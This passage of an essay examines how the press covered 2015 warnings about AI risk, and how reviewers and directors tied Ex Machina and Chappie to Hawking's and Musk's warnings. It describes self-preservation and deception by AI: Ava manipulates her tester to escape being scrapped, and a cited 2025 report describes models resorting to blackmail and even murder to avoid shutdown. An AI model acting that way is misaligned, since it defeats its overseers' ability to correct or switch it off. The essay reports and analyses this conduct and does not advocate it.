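The BBC's article fits this description almost perfectly. It has no interviews, and the only person it quotes by name is Hawking, from six weeks before. CNET's fits less well, because Statt's opening paragraphs mention neither man and credit the letter to the founders of DeepMind, professors at MIT, and staff at IBM and Microsoft. Sofge also went beyond his evidence, because he made claims about journalists' intentions but reported no conversation with any of them. He told readers that many journalists "are lying to you", and in a post to the technology site Slashdot under the name malachiorion, he wrote that reporters were getting the story wrong "on purpose" (*An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing AI*, 2015).

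Sofge did talk to two people behind the letter. Selman told him that its purpose was to calm the hysteria and draw attention to nearer problems. Selman said the press went for the "really extreme angle" of AI taking over, which was "not that big of a worry for us". He thought it a suitable project for "a few people", much as a few physicists might calculate the effects of a cosmic disaster. He was interested instead in a system that people give a broad goal and that reaches it in a way they had not anticipated. This is Bostrom's worry about a misspecified goal, applied to weaker machines, though Sofge treated it as a sensible alternative to the fear of superintelligence. The two camps were closer than Sofge's article suggests, and disagreed about how capable such a system might become.

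Viktoriya Krakovna, one of the institute's founders, was alarmed that reporters had focused almost entirely on superintelligence. She had wanted to show that AI researchers were "a community of responsible people". Sofge thought the press was punishing the institute for being broad-minded enough to include the question at all.

After Musk gave the institute $10 million, Sofge had to add an update. He conceded that he had either "underplayed" its interest in acting on superintelligence soon or underestimated "just how panicked Elon Musk is". The correction was grudging but important, because Sofge had told readers that superintelligence was a side issue for the people behind the letter. The conference programme, which included a three-hour session on the intelligence explosion, suggests otherwise. Sofge was also selective in his sources. Selman was a good choice, but the article leaves out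 Russell, who had given a talk in Puerto Rico on the long-term future of AI.

Selman also gave technical reasons for his doubts. He said that something possible in principle can still be out of reach, because many problems grow so fast that extra computing power hardly helps. He expected machines to match people at particular skills, such as speech and vision, within 10 or 20 years. He was much less sure that they would become "great programmers, or great mathematicians", and thought the barriers "may actually be fundamental".

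By late 2026 AI had done major work in both programming and mathematics. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (July 2026) described moving a software project of about 535,000 lines into another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Anthropic's model Claude. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, September 2026). In November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. These results don't settle whether improvement will run away, since Selman's point about diminishing returns is separate. But Sofge had asked, almost rhetorically, whether a machine could program itself that well even in principle, and the results weaken the case he rested on that question.

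Selman's tone had changed well before then. In The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018), he called the systems researchers were building "very powerful" and added that "we cannot understand their impact."

### "Not AI researchers"

Sofge's most influential complaint was that neither Musk nor Hawking studied AI. Two weeks later, after Bill Gates had also expressed concern, he repeated it in Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015). This time he interviewed Dileep George and Scott Phoenix, the founders of Vicarious; Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook; and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, a pioneer of the learning methods behind most recent progress. He said he had picked them for their research, not their opinions. None was worried about superintelligence arriving suddenly.

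Musk had written that the leading AI companies recognised the danger and had taken "great steps to ensure safety". But when Sofge asked Vicarious, one of Musk's investments, he learned that the company was doing nothing about superintelligence. This weakens the idea that Musk's investments gave him a special view of the danger. Sofge got no answer from DeepMind, however, and its founders had made an AI ethics board a condition of selling the company to Google.

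By March, the researchers were worried about the publicity itself, as Popular Science reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*. Bengio thought that fear-mongering might drive away students and investors, and that "crazy people" might come to see researchers as targets. George said his profession had a duty to teach the public "the difference between Hollywood and reality".

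But many AI researchers had signed the letter. Russell is first on the institute's list of prominent signatories, Musk is 37th and Hawking 46th, and nearly everyone above Musk and Hawking worked in AI. Reporters could have known this on the first day, because CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Cambridge centre that Hawking advised, began its list of names with Russell, then the president of the field's main professional society, then a research director at Microsoft. When *AI Magazine* reprinted *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) at the end of the year, its editor counted nearly 7,000 signatures.

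But George, Phoenix, LeCun and Bengio had also signed, and they are ninth, tenth, eleventh and thirteenth on the list. These are the four experts Sofge cited against the panic that the letter had supposedly caused. A letter mild enough for LeCun to sign is good evidence that leading researchers wanted work on safety, but it is no evidence that they feared extinction. Anyone who cites it as evidence of that fear repeats CNET's mistake in support of the other side.

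The blogger Scott Alexander replied more directly in May 2015. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* begins by recalling that in 2007 people said they would listen when anyone besides "random Internet crackpots" was worried. Once Hawking, Musk and Gates were worried, Alexander wrote, people said they would listen to real experts instead. So he listed ten living researchers, along with Alan Turing and I. J. Good. David McAllester, whose work influenced the chess computer Deep Blue, had called self-improving machines an "incredibly dangerous scenario". Richard Sutton, co-author of the most widely used textbook on learning by trial and error, had told the Puerto Rico conference that future AIs "will not be under our control".

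The list shows that informed people took the subject seriously, but not how many, because Alexander chose them for their views. He also counted anyone who expected superintelligence soon, even those who didn't fear it, such as Hans Moravec, who looked forward to robots as humanity's heirs. One reader objected that people who believe in superintelligence are more likely to go into AI, much as believers in life on Mars go into astrophysics. Alexander replied neatly, though without removing the bias, that critics could dismiss the researchers as biased or the outsiders as ignorant, but that a person who did both had ruled out trusting anyone.

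Alexander's better argument was that the sceptics and the worried agreed on what to do. Both thought human-level AI was a long way off, opposed a ban on research, and wanted a few clever people to start on the problem. He quoted LeCun, the loudest sceptic, as saying that even a very unlikely and distant risk called for thought and precautions. Alexander thought the real dispute was over whether AI might improve so suddenly that people would need to prepare beforehand. Krakovna (2015) took up the list within days in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*. She complained that the media "relentlessly focuses" on Musk, Hawking and Gates, and was encouraged to find so little controversy behind the coverage.

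In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran an AI institute in Seattle and had also signed the letter, published a survey under a headline saying that experts did not see superintelligent AI as a threat. Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni had asked only when superintelligence would come. About two-thirds of his respondents chose "more than 25 years", and he had counted that as a lack of concern. Russell was one of them, and he was very concerned. When Bostrom had asked highly cited AI researchers about the danger itself, more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly for humanity. "Badly" covered anything from a poor outcome on balance to a catastrophe, so the figure is not an estimate of extinction risk. Even so, the replies were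 far from the unanimous calm that Sofge described.

The objection was fair as a complaint about whom journalists quoted, since they had Russell available and went to Hawking. It was a weak reason to dismiss the warning even in 2015, and it has grown weaker because several of the experts have since changed their minds, or at least their emphasis. Goudarzi (2023) reported that Geoffrey Hinton and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, both signatories in 2015, had signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute was calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely. *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI labs to stop* (Nolan, 2025) still named celebrities first, but the godfathers included Bengio,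 so the BBC's 2015 headline about experts who wanted to rein in AI research would have been roughly right by then.

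## Ex Machina: warnings in the reviews and a director who did not share them

*Ex Machina* opened in Britain on 23 January 2015, twelve days after the Future of Life Institute published its open letter and about seven weeks after Hawking's BBC interview. It reached American cinemas on 10 April. Several critics quoted a recent warning in the first sentence of their reviews. Alex Garland, who wrote and directed the film, told Motherboard that he had written the first draft about four years earlier, so he can't have been responding to the same warnings. Journalists still asked him about Hawking and Musk. He thought the two men had a point, but he was far more hopeful about AI than either of them.

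In the film, Caleb, a young coder at a huge search-engine company, wins a week at the remote home of its founder, Nathan. Nathan wants him to judge whether Ava, a robot with a woman's face and a partly transparent body, is conscious. Ava flirts with Caleb, warns him not to trust Nathan and persuades him to help her escape. Nathan then explains that the real test was whether she could manipulate a lonely young man into freeing her. She gets out anyway, kills Nathan and leaves Caleb locked in the house.

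### What the critics did with the warnings

Some critics used the warning only to set a mood. Time Out's three-star review of *Ex Machina* opened with Hawking's remark about the end of the human race. The critic then explained that no robot had yet passed the Turing test, which requires a machine to fool people into believing they are talking to a human, and wondered what the first one to pass might look like. The critic answered, "Pretty damn slinky, as it happens", and didn't mention Hawking again.

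City AM's critic cited Hawking and Musk to call the film timely, then dropped them just as quickly. The critic also warned that the plot only works if "obviously smart people are capable of mind-boggling stupidity". For anyone worried about AI, that is one of the film's more realistic features. Musk's story, for example, is about a man with a pentagram and holy water who is sure he can control the demon he has summoned.

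TheWrap's critic placed *Ex Machina* "somewhere in between" Hawking's terror of machines and the sympathy that most robot films show for robots. The review ends with a joke that if future robots are as dull as Ava, "Hawking might have nothing to worry about". The critic meant that Ava was a thin character, but a dull machine can still be dangerous, as Bostrom's paperclip machine would be.

Carrie Rickey began her Truthdig review with Musk's warning about summoning the demon, but she focused on the inventor rather than the machine. She called Nathan a "surrogate for the Musks and Brins and Zuckerbergs of that world", which made Musk a model for the kind of person he had warned about. That is a fair reading, since Musk did invest in AI. Rickey also asked whether artificial beings threaten their makers through "manipulation, murder and rape", but she took her examples from older films and did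 not say why a machine would do any of this.

HuffPost's reviewer mentioned that Musk, Hawking, Gates and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak were worried, then set their worries aside. To show that AI was close, the reviewer cited Siri, Google Now and Cortana, the same three phone assistants that Hawking and his co-authors had called mere symptoms a year earlier. The reviewer found the "genius" of *Ex Machina* in its raising better questions "instead of worrying" about a war with robots. One is whether people should switch off a thinking machine or respect its right to live. That question is serious, but it assumes that people would be able to switch the machine off, which Bostrom had not taken for granted.

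Kemp was the only one of these critics who gave any reason for the danger. In *Film of the week*, a *Sight & Sound* review on the British Film Institute's website, he reported Hawking's warning that computers "could soon start to redesign themselves" much faster than humans evolve. That is the core of Hawking's argument, though the word "soon" is Kemp's. Kemp called such concerns "paranoid" and said they were nothing new. Karel Čapek had written a play in 1920 about intelligent machines that rise up against their makers. Decades later, Fredric Brown wrote a very short story in which people switch on a supercomputer and ask whether there is a God, and it replies that now there is.

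These precedents make the warning look like one more old story, but the age of the plot is no evidence for or against Hawking's claim about what machines could do. By the end of the review, Kemp no longer mentions computers that redesign themselves and instead asks what will happen if androids "all gang up".

Even Singularity Weblog, whose readers had a special interest in the subject, distorted the warnings. Its *Ex Machina Film Review* said Hawking had warned of an "imminent threat", which he had not done.

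### Garland's answers

Kemp noticed that Garland's sympathies were "ultimately with the android", and the interviews confirm it. HuffPost's interviewer began by telling Garland that Hawking and Musk had been "warning us that AI is bad news". Garland, more careful than any of the critics, declined to judge the warnings. He said that quotations lose their context, and that Hawking's "sound bite" came from "a bigger, more complex argument", which he would misrepresent by replying to the sound bite alone.

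Garland was readier to answer in Popular Science's *Writer/Director Alex Garland Discusses His Latest AI-Inspired Film ‘Ex Machina’*, where the interviewer asked whether he agreed with the two men that people should fear "the robots to come". He said it was "correct to be cautious" and that even alarm might be justified, as long as it didn't make people give up the work. He compared AI to nuclear power, as he did in most of these conversations and as his characters do when they discuss Robert Oppenheimer. He said nuclear technology could destroy mankind, but a system of "checks and balances" had prevented it. He called his own attitude "cautious optimism".

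Musk had used the same comparison when he called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes", and he later favoured regulatory oversight at MIT. Garland and Musk therefore agreed more about what to do than the interviewers implied. But the nuclear comparison is limited, because a reactor doesn't make plans and governments had years to build controls around nuclear weapons after the first ones destroyed two cities. The sudden leap to superintelligence that Bostrom feared would leave no time to learn from a first accident.

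Garland also said almost everywhere that if something is possible, somebody will do it. He concluded that there was no point in debating whether to create a conscious machine, only in deciding how to deal with one. This conclusion is too hasty, because even if such machines are inevitable, people can still affect how soon they arrive and how much preparation comes first. The open letter had called for such preparation.

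Garland was more hopeful about AI than most interviewers seem to have expected. He told HuffPost that AIs might be "smarter and more reasonable than we are" about some things, and that people needed to "get over" their dislike of the idea. He said humanity would eventually "die on this rock", but machines might survive interstellar travel and carry on some meaningful part of us. WIRED's editors turned this into a headline, which Siegel (2015) passed on to an audience of roboticists in *Ex Machina’s Director on why A.I. is humanity’s last hope*.

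Garland and Hawking were describing much the same event. Hawking had said that humans would be "superseded", while Garland liked the idea of a successor and compared making one to having a child. But whether the outcome is good depends on what the successor is like. A paperclip machine might also outlast humanity, and it would preserve nothing that Garland valued.

Garland told Motherboard, "I find people more scary than anything else." In another interview, reported in the Washington Free Beacon's *‘Ex Machina’*, he said he understood Musk's and Hawking's anxiety but began "from a position of hope and interest". He described his film as "paranoid not about AIs, but about big tech companies", which he said needed oversight because they had so much power, whether or not they were doing anything wrong.

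Garland went further in Scientific American's *The Inner Lives of Robots*, where he suspected that the current run of AI films had "nothing to do with AIs" and was really about surveillance. While he was raising money for *Ex Machina*, one person involved doubted that audiences would believe a mobile phone could gather so much data about its owner, but accepted the walking, talking robot. Then Edward Snowden revealed how much data American intelligence agencies were collecting. If Garland was right, the critics who opened their reviews with Hawking linked the film to the wrong news story.

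Garland answered most candidly in Engadget's *'Ex Machina' director embraces the rise of superintelligent AI*, where he sounded more worried than the headline suggests. He said there were "a lot of legitimate reasons to be scared of superintelligence" and mentioned machines that control drones and decide whom to kill. Although he was promoting his film at the time, he also conceded that it might not help, because it encourages people to imagine AIs as humanlike when "they probably won't be". Bostrom had made a similar point about films.

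The film's star may have disagreed with the director. Metro US's *Oscar Isaac*, an interview with the actor who plays Nathan, has a headline in which he says we're right to fear a robot uprising.

### Control and rights

Garland disagreed with the researchers mainly on moral grounds. When Scientific American's Seth Fletcher suggested that the film shows AIs would be impossible to control, Garland replied that people "shouldn't be trying to control them, because they would come with rights". He then brought up the scientists who had met in Puerto Rico. He said they had promised in their letter to ensure that AIs do what people want, and he agreed with that, "provided they're not self-aware".

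He defended Ava on the same principle. He described her to Popular Science as a sentient creature in prison who has to act in a way that gets her out. He said that anyone who sees "a woman in a glass box" will find her behaviour much more reasonable.

The signatories had left this question aside, and it deserved an answer. If a machine can suffer, making it obedient looks like a kind of slavery. But a creature with rights can still be dangerous. Ava left Caleb trapped, although he had rights too and had only tried to free her.

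There is also some tension with Garland's trust in checks and balances, which are a way of controlling whoever holds power. He probably meant limits similar to those on a human official. He told Engadget that a human mind is "fantastically dangerous" with the powers of Stalin or Pol Pot, and that this was a reason to restrict an AI's power, not to reject AI. Such limits work well for a machine about as capable as a person, but they are much less reassuring for one that can outwit the people meant to check it.

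### How well the film fits the argument

Ava's treatment of Caleb is the part of *Ex Machina* closest to the researchers' concerns. Nathan brings Caleb in to examine her, and she deceives Caleb because she needs him to open the doors. Nathan has already scrapped earlier models and will probably scrap her, so she has good reason to hurry. Bostrom's paperclip machine would also try to avoid being shut down. The film also shows how a test can fail because of the person giving it. Nathan picked Caleb for the job and, as Kemp pointed out, checked what pornography he watched so that Ava would be his type.

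Stone (2025), in *Science fiction warned AI could end humanity*, later reported similar behaviour in experiments on real systems, in which advanced models resorted to blackmail, corporate espionage and even murder to avoid being turned off. Yoshua Bengio told her that an AI doesn't have to be self-aware to be an existential threat. Melanie Mitchell, who studies intelligence at the Santa Fe Institute, thought that models might misbehave partly because they had learned from stories about rogue AI and were playing the part. If so, stories like Ava's may have contributed to the problem. But Mitchell asked what difference playing a part would make to the people affected.

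The film's main question is whether Ava feels anything, and Bengio's point shows why that is the wrong question for judging risk. Garland had spent years arguing with a friend about whether a machine could ever be sentient, and he got the idea for the film while reading a book on consciousness by Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London. Whether Ava has feelings matters a great deal for how people should treat her, but it matters less for Caleb's safety, because an Ava who felt nothing and only had the goal of leaving could have told him the same lies as one who hated her prison.

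Geoff White made a related complaint in *Ex Machina*, a blog post for Channel 4 (White, 2015). He thought the film exploited the headlines about Hawking and Gates but gave a "deeply misleading picture of the threat", because Ava's intelligence is human intelligence in an artificial body. He saw "no logical reason" for her to leave. She can't breed, so he thought she would do better to stay in the house, impersonate Nathan and run his company.

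White was right about the film in general, but Ava's escape is a poor example. A machine can have any goal, so if Ava wanted to stand in a crowd on a city street, where the film leaves her, leaving was logical. His alternative ending, in which an AI quietly takes over a giant company, is more useful than his objection because it is much closer to what Bostrom feared than Ava's escape is.

Garland had written a stranger ending. In Y Combinator's *Ex Machina's Scientific Advisor* (2017), a podcast interview, Shanahan said the script called for the audience to see through Ava's eyes as she speaks to the helicopter pilot who will fly her away. They would see waveforms and facial recognition vectors, and the view was meant to seem "utterly alien". The film-makers tried a rough version and cut it. Shanahan objected to a smile that Ava gives when she is alone, which he found "too human", but Garland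 thought it important and kept it. With the alien shot and without the smile, audiences might have felt less sure that they understood Ava and what she wanted.

The film differs from the warnings in two other ways. Critics kept introducing it with Hawking's name, but it lacks the self-improvement that alarmed him, because Nathan designs each new model and Ava doesn't improve herself. Nathan also works alone in the wilderness, so the danger seems to come from one arrogant drunk. Getting rid of him would not stop the kind of race that Shanahan described in a Cambridge lecture, which IBTimes UK reported in February 2015. Shanahan blamed commercial pressure and governments that build military systems "just in case the others do it".

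The film handles secrecy better. Nathan's house is an extreme case of what concerned Adam Rutherford, a science writer and broadcaster who also advised Garland. He told The Sunday Post he was worried that many of the biggest advances were happening in "closed environments, in private corporations".

A writer for The Conversation thought it was a mistake to connect the film with warnings about AI. After its American premiere at the South by Southwest festival in March, the writer argued that the film is about "a male fantasy" of a perfect and submissive sex robot, and about men's fear of a woman who fights back. The AI is "incidental", as it is in *The Stepford Wives*, a horror film in which the women of a town become obedient automata. Garland's own description of Ava as a woman in a glass box supports this reading. It explains more of the film than Hawking's warning does, but not all of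 it, because the plot depends on a test and on a machine that sees through it.

The same writer argued that Gates, Musk and Hawking had given "more credence" to the idea, familiar from *Terminator*, that machines will turn on humanity, and that the press had then ignored more careful statements, such as a remark in the Future of Life Institute's research document about "overall scepticism" over an intelligence explosion. The writer offered no evidence of what the public believed, but the complaint about the press is sound, since stories about the letter appeared beside Terminator pictures. The article ends with a weaker argument, that a real Ava would have to stay near a socket because even a phone battery barely lasts a day. This is an objection to robots with bodies, which neither Hawking's argument nor Bostrom's requires.

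### The adviser and the trailer

Shanahan did much of the explaining that the reviews left out. He told Colin Smith, of Imperial's communications office, that he seemed to have influenced the film mainly through his book, before Garland wrote the screenplay, and that he prompted only a few tiny changes to the script. When the film came out, he helped publicize it at special screenings with panel discussions and in "numerous media interviews". The publicity gave journalists an AI researcher to talk to, something Erik Sofge had accused them of not wanting.

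Murray Shanahan was asked mostly about Hawking. The press office at his university, Imperial College London, had already presented the two men as opponents in *Professor Murray Shanahan replies to Stephen Hawking*. The piece quoted Hawking at length but did not quote Shanahan. It described Shanahan as one of many academics with a "less pessimistic outlook" and offered a video in which he introduces AI. But he also said that AI researchers should probably start thinking about the existential risks Hawking had raised, according to the encyclopedia entry *Murray Shanahan*.

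The Sunday Post began by asking Shanahan how long the human race had left "if Stephen Hawking is correct". He replied, "I think a good long while." He saw no prospect of anything like Ava in the next ten years, but quite a good chance of human-level AI within a hundred. He thought that Musk and Hawking had given the impression that it was "about to happen", and that the media often left out the timescales. In Stuff's feature *Ex Machina*, which also begins with Hawking and Musk, he said that "the one thing the media hates is a balanced message". He added that there was sophisticated thinking behind Hawking's views, but that it was lost in a 20-second soundbite.

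The longer format let IBTimes UK report the two routes to human-level AI that Shanahan set out in his lecture. One leads to a ruthless optimiser with no moral reasoning, much like Bostrom's paperclip machine. The other leads to a machine modelled on human psychology, perhaps even on the human brain, with empathy and the ability to form relationships. Shanahan preferred the second, hoping for "harmonious co-existence". He also advised people not to pay much attention to Hollywood films, though the editors illustrated the article with a still from *Ex Machina*.

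The picture was more apt than they may have intended, because the film is a good objection to Shanahan's preference. Ava is humanlike, she can form something that looks like a relationship, and she leaves a man to die. Human psychology includes deceit and indifference as well as empathy. *Minds Like Ours* (2015), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's summary of the lecture, gives the better argument for his side, which is that an AI engineered from first principles would reach its goals in ways that are hard to predict and therefore hard to control. A humanlike machine might be dangerous in ways people have some experience of.

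Before the film expanded across the country on 24 April, its American distributor, A24, released a new trailer with soundbites from Musk, Hawking, Gates and Google's co-founder Larry Page, MovieWeb reported. SlashFilm's *Great New 'Ex Machina' Trailer Warns Of The Arrival Of Artificial* noted that A24 had cut the trailer for a wide audience. The trailer ended with Gates's line "I don't understand why some people are not concerned."

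Journalists had until then used films to make the warnings topical, but A24 used the warnings to promote a film, two weeks after the film's director had declined to discuss a soundbite of Hawking's because it lacked context. Trade writers repeated the message. TweakTown's *Final 'Ex Machina' trailer filled with tech giants AI concerns* counted all four men as worried, including Page, whose company had bought DeepMind. CinemaBlend's *Chilling New Ex Machina Trailer Warns Of The Dangers Of A.I* said the trailer made it "abundantly clear that this stuff COULD actually happen". The quotations showed only that famous people were concerned about AI, and none of those people had been talking about Ava.

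### Ten years later

The film won an Oscar for its visual effects, and its title became familiar enough that the researchers Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz used it in their coding scheme for newspaper articles about AI. By the film's tenth anniversary, most people's idea of AI had changed. Washington Square News (2025), a student newspaper, wrote that the media had been full of androids in 2015. The AI that people used in 2025 was a chatbot with no body, and Stone reported that it could pass versions of the Turing test.

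Hill therefore took a different lesson from the film in *Alex Garland’s Directorial Debut Is Still A Timely Reminder Of What Makes*, which doesn't mention Hawking or Musk. Today's chatbots "probably won't murder you", he wrote, but people who believe their phone sympathizes with them are making Caleb's mistake. In October 2026 the Norwegian critic Cahtrine Knudsen wrote in Montages' *Arbeiderne som forsvant* about how easily people become hooked on machines that play on their need to be understood, and about robots that learn from human feelings how to manipulate us. Both critics wrote about persuasion, the part of the film that best fits the researchers' worries, and explained why it mattered without predicting the end of the human race.

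InBetweenDrafts' *‘Ex Machina’ at 10* (2025) still presented the film as a warning, with a subtitle about how Garland "predicted the AI apocalypse". Garland had not predicted one, and that spring he was still making his 2015 argument, though less patiently. In BroBible's *We Asked ‘Ex Machina’ Director Alex Garland About ChatGPT’s New Ability To*, he said the problem was "not actually AI itself" but the people who run the companies, who had more power than politicians and were accountable to nobody. In Film Stories' *28 Years Later interview* (2025), he said he had "an intense dislike of tech companies and their leaders", though he still considered himself an optimist. By June 2026, at least one headline writer shared his view of the story. The title of Staniforth (2026), *Before Marvel's Moon Knight, Oscar Isaac Was The Villain Of An Acclaimed*, identifies Nathan, Isaac's character, as the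 villain.

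## Chappie: a friendly robot set against the warnings

*Chappie* opened in American cinemas on 6 March 2015, between the British and American releases of *Ex Machina*. Its robot is gentle. Deon, an engineer at a weapons company in Johannesburg, wants to give a scrapped police robot consciousness. Gangsters who need help with a robbery kidnap him, and they bring the robot up. The villain is Deon's colleague Vincent, who hates AI and has built the Moose, a huge armed machine that a human has to steer. Although the film's main opponent of AI is a violent bully, journalists quoted Hawking to give the other side of the argument.

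Hugh Jackman, who plays Vincent, also made the connection. In February he told Spanish journalists that the director, Neill Blomkamp, had given the villain "a very valid argument against artificial intelligence", according to BroadwayWorld's *Hugh Jackman Attends First-Ever Holographic Press Conference to Talk CHAPPIE* (2015). He added that Vincent was "not alone", since Gates and Hawking had apparently given warnings as well. But Vincent's objection is religious, unlike theirs. Blomkamp explained at a New York press conference, transcribed by Collider, that Vincent thinks anyone who creates an AI is "walking into God's territory", whereas Hawking's warning was about self-improving machines.

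NBC News' *'Chappie' Doesn't Think Robots Will Destroy the World* puts a fictional robot on one side of the debate in its headline. The reporter began with Hawking's line about the end of the human race, then discussed the *Terminator* films, and then wrote that AI had a friend in *Chappie*. Blomkamp argued the robot's side. He imagined something with a thousand times human intelligence looking at human problems, and said the benefit "would be immeasurable". He attributed people's fear to "an emotional gut reaction".

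The article is better than its headline, because the reporter included the paperclip example and added, "It's not like they're evil." But the next part, headed "Why robots won't kill us", mostly addresses a different worry, that robots will be aggressive. Blomkamp pointed out that robots have no biological drives, and the reporter added that they don't need to impress mates or protect their young. That is a fair reply to the worry about aggression, but it doesn't address the paperclip example, in which the machine causes harm without any such drives.

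Alan Winfield of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory gave a more relevant reply, saying that nobody would buy dangerous robots, so manufacturers would build advanced robots as carefully as they build the ones that assemble cars. This argument works for faults that engineers can find and fix, but Bostrom feared that the first serious fault in a superintelligent machine might leave nobody able to fix it. Winfield also compared the step from Siri to the talking assistant in the film *Her* to the step from spaceflight to faster-than-light travel. That comparison is less convincing now that people hold long conversations with chatbots.

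### Fletcher's question

Seth Fletcher, who also interviewed Garland about *Ex Machina*, went to see *Chappie* to find out how it treated the question of whether people should embrace or fear AI. He enjoyed the film and thought it ridiculous. In Scientific American's *What Chappie Says, and Doesn't Say, About Artificial Intelligence*, he found the beginnings of an idea in it, that robots will become whatever people make them. The gangsters turn Chappie into a criminal, while Deon tries to steer him away from crime. But Fletcher thought the larger theme, that humans are rotten and a robot is their last hope, only swapped the usual heroes and villains and was "too simplistic to count as a real argument about AI".

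Fletcher then described the real debate as having two sides. Musk, Hawking and Bostrom warned that superintelligent machines could be an existential threat, while AI researchers and experts thought these fears misplaced. This division left no room for a worried AI researcher such as Russell. Fletcher named Bostrom but didn't give his reasoning, while NBC's reporter explained the paper clip argument but credited it only to "AI experts". A reader would have needed both articles to connect Bostrom with the argument.

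Fletcher cited a *Nature* paper from a week earlier, in which researchers at Google's DeepMind reported that one program could teach itself 49 Atari video games with very little input and play about half of them as well as a human. Fletcher admitted that this was a long way from Chappie or Skynet, but said it showed that a discussion of AI's risks and benefits was not "paranoid, frivolous, or fantastical".

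The result could support about that much. A program that learns dozens of games without separate instructions for each is a step towards general ability, and the warnings depend on machines one day having it. The program doesn't show that such a machine would be dangerous or would improve itself. Still, Fletcher gave readers a recent fact about real machines, which few of the critics who quoted Hawking had done. He could also have pointed out that the program's aim, a high score, is a simple example of a goal that a machine pursues exactly as written.

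### The expert the publicists offered

Fletcher also mentioned that the film's publicists had made a Caltech robotics expert available to reporters, though he conceded that the expert hadn't worked on the film. He took this as a sign that they were serious about how the film portrayed AI. Offering an expert was also a good way to get the film covered in the science pages, outside the film reviews.

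He didn't name the roboticist, but it was almost certainly Wolfgang Fink, a physicist at Caltech and the University of Arizona who was developing robots to explore other planets. At least ten outlets quoted or interviewed Fink about *Chappie*, including NBC, Brain Blogger's *Chappie* (2015), the religion site Beliefnet, and SciFi4Me's science fiction programme *LIVE FROM THE BUNKER*. So many editors are unlikely to have chosen the same planetary roboticist independently. The Christian Science Monitor's *How soon can we build a 'Chappie'?* repeated a quotation of Fink's from another outlet, and also included Musk's tweet about nukes and its own interview with a sceptical professor.

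The outlets disagreed about whether Fink had advised on the film. In Live Science's *'Chappie'*, Tanya Lewis wrote that he "did not advise on the film". Loren Grush wrote in Popular Science's *Why A Real CHAPPiE Robot Would Be More Of A Mystery* that he had "consulted on the film", and the article's subheading called him "the movie's A.I. expert". According to SD Times, a trade publication for software developers, Fink received information about the production so that he could assess its portrayal of AI. This may explain the confusion, since he would have been a commentator briefed by the studio, and a reporter in a hurry could easily have mistaken him for an adviser.

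In *Is a Self-Aware Robot Like Chappie Possible?*, Rojas wrote that he was invited to a screening and a press conference, where Blomkamp doubted that humanity could ever produce an AI like Chappie. This made Rojas curious, so he interviewed Fink. Erik Sofge had complained in January that reporters wrote about AI without talking to experts. In this case they did talk to one, but the studio seems to have chosen him, and he did not specialise in the risks of AI.

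The film took a cheerful view of AI, but Fink, the studio's expert, was closer to Hawking than the director was. He told Rojas that a mobile machine whose reactions nobody could predict would be "a threat to humanity", and he thought one possible within a lifetime. He told Lewis that if such a system got out of control, "then we have created a monster". He told SD Times that he would share Hawking's and Musk's concerns about truly autonomous systems.

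Two articles gave very different impressions of his views on timing. NBC reported that he wasn't sure anyone would ever build a self-aware robot, and that it probably wouldn't happen for a very long time. In Smithsonian magazine's *How Close Are We to Creating a Real-Life Chappie?*, he said the breakthrough "could literally happen any time now". These views can be reconciled, since he expected a sudden advance at a time nobody could predict, but few people will have read both articles.

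His definitions were also a problem. He told SD Times that AI was "exclusively rule-based" and that a machine that learned, like Chappie, was something else. That definition would exclude DeepMind's Atari program. He told Lewis, more helpfully, that existing neural networks could learn rules and even behaviours from data.

### Blomkamp's optimism

The press presented Blomkamp as an optimist about AI, but he doubted that anyone could build it. Popular Mechanics contrasted Musk's and Hawking's alarm with a director for whom "optimism overpowers the concerns", and in the same article highlighted his remark that he wasn't sure humans could create AI as films imagine it. He told Taylor (2015), in *Neill Blomkamp's futurist fixation*, that he had been convinced that they could when he started work on *Chappie*, but had since come to doubt it "in some spiritual sense". His optimism and his doubt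 are compatible, but neither answers Hawking's warning about what might happen if people did succeed.

Blomkamp started from the same premise as the scientists' 2014 op-ed. He told the New York press conference that evolution had made a thinking creature out of carbon and water, so nothing in physics prevents people from designing a better one. Hawking and his co-authors had warned that people might be unable to control such a machine, but Blomkamp hoped it might "empathize to a far greater degree than we can", reasoning that altruism has helped animals to survive.

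This inference is weak because altruism benefits animals that need each other, and a superintelligent machine might not need anybody. Blomkamp had also told NBC that an AI would be free of animals' biological limits. If that means it wouldn't inherit their aggression, it wouldn't inherit their kindness either.

Blomkamp was aware of the difficulty. In a Telegraph interview quoted in The Humanist's review of the film, he wondered how anyone could write morality into code and asked, "How do you tell an organism to be ethical?" Bostrom and Russell were asking nearly the same question. Blomkamp concluded only that it wasn't "a slam-dunk" that AI would wipe people out. Hawking might have accepted that, since he had said only that it "could".

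He also made the robot friendly because robots in Hollywood films always blow people up, so he thought, "I'll just go the other way." Good-story bias can therefore produce kind machines as well as killers. A kind robot was a fresher idea in 2015, but that is no reason to expect real robots to be kind.

Blomkamp imagined a real AI as much less endearing than Chappie. He told Taylor that it would run on servers, copy itself to every computer it could reach, and probably choose an efficient body that didn't look human. None of the articles that contrasted him with Hawking used this description, though it is closer to the warnings than anything in his film. Blomkamp also doubted that films change anyone's politics.

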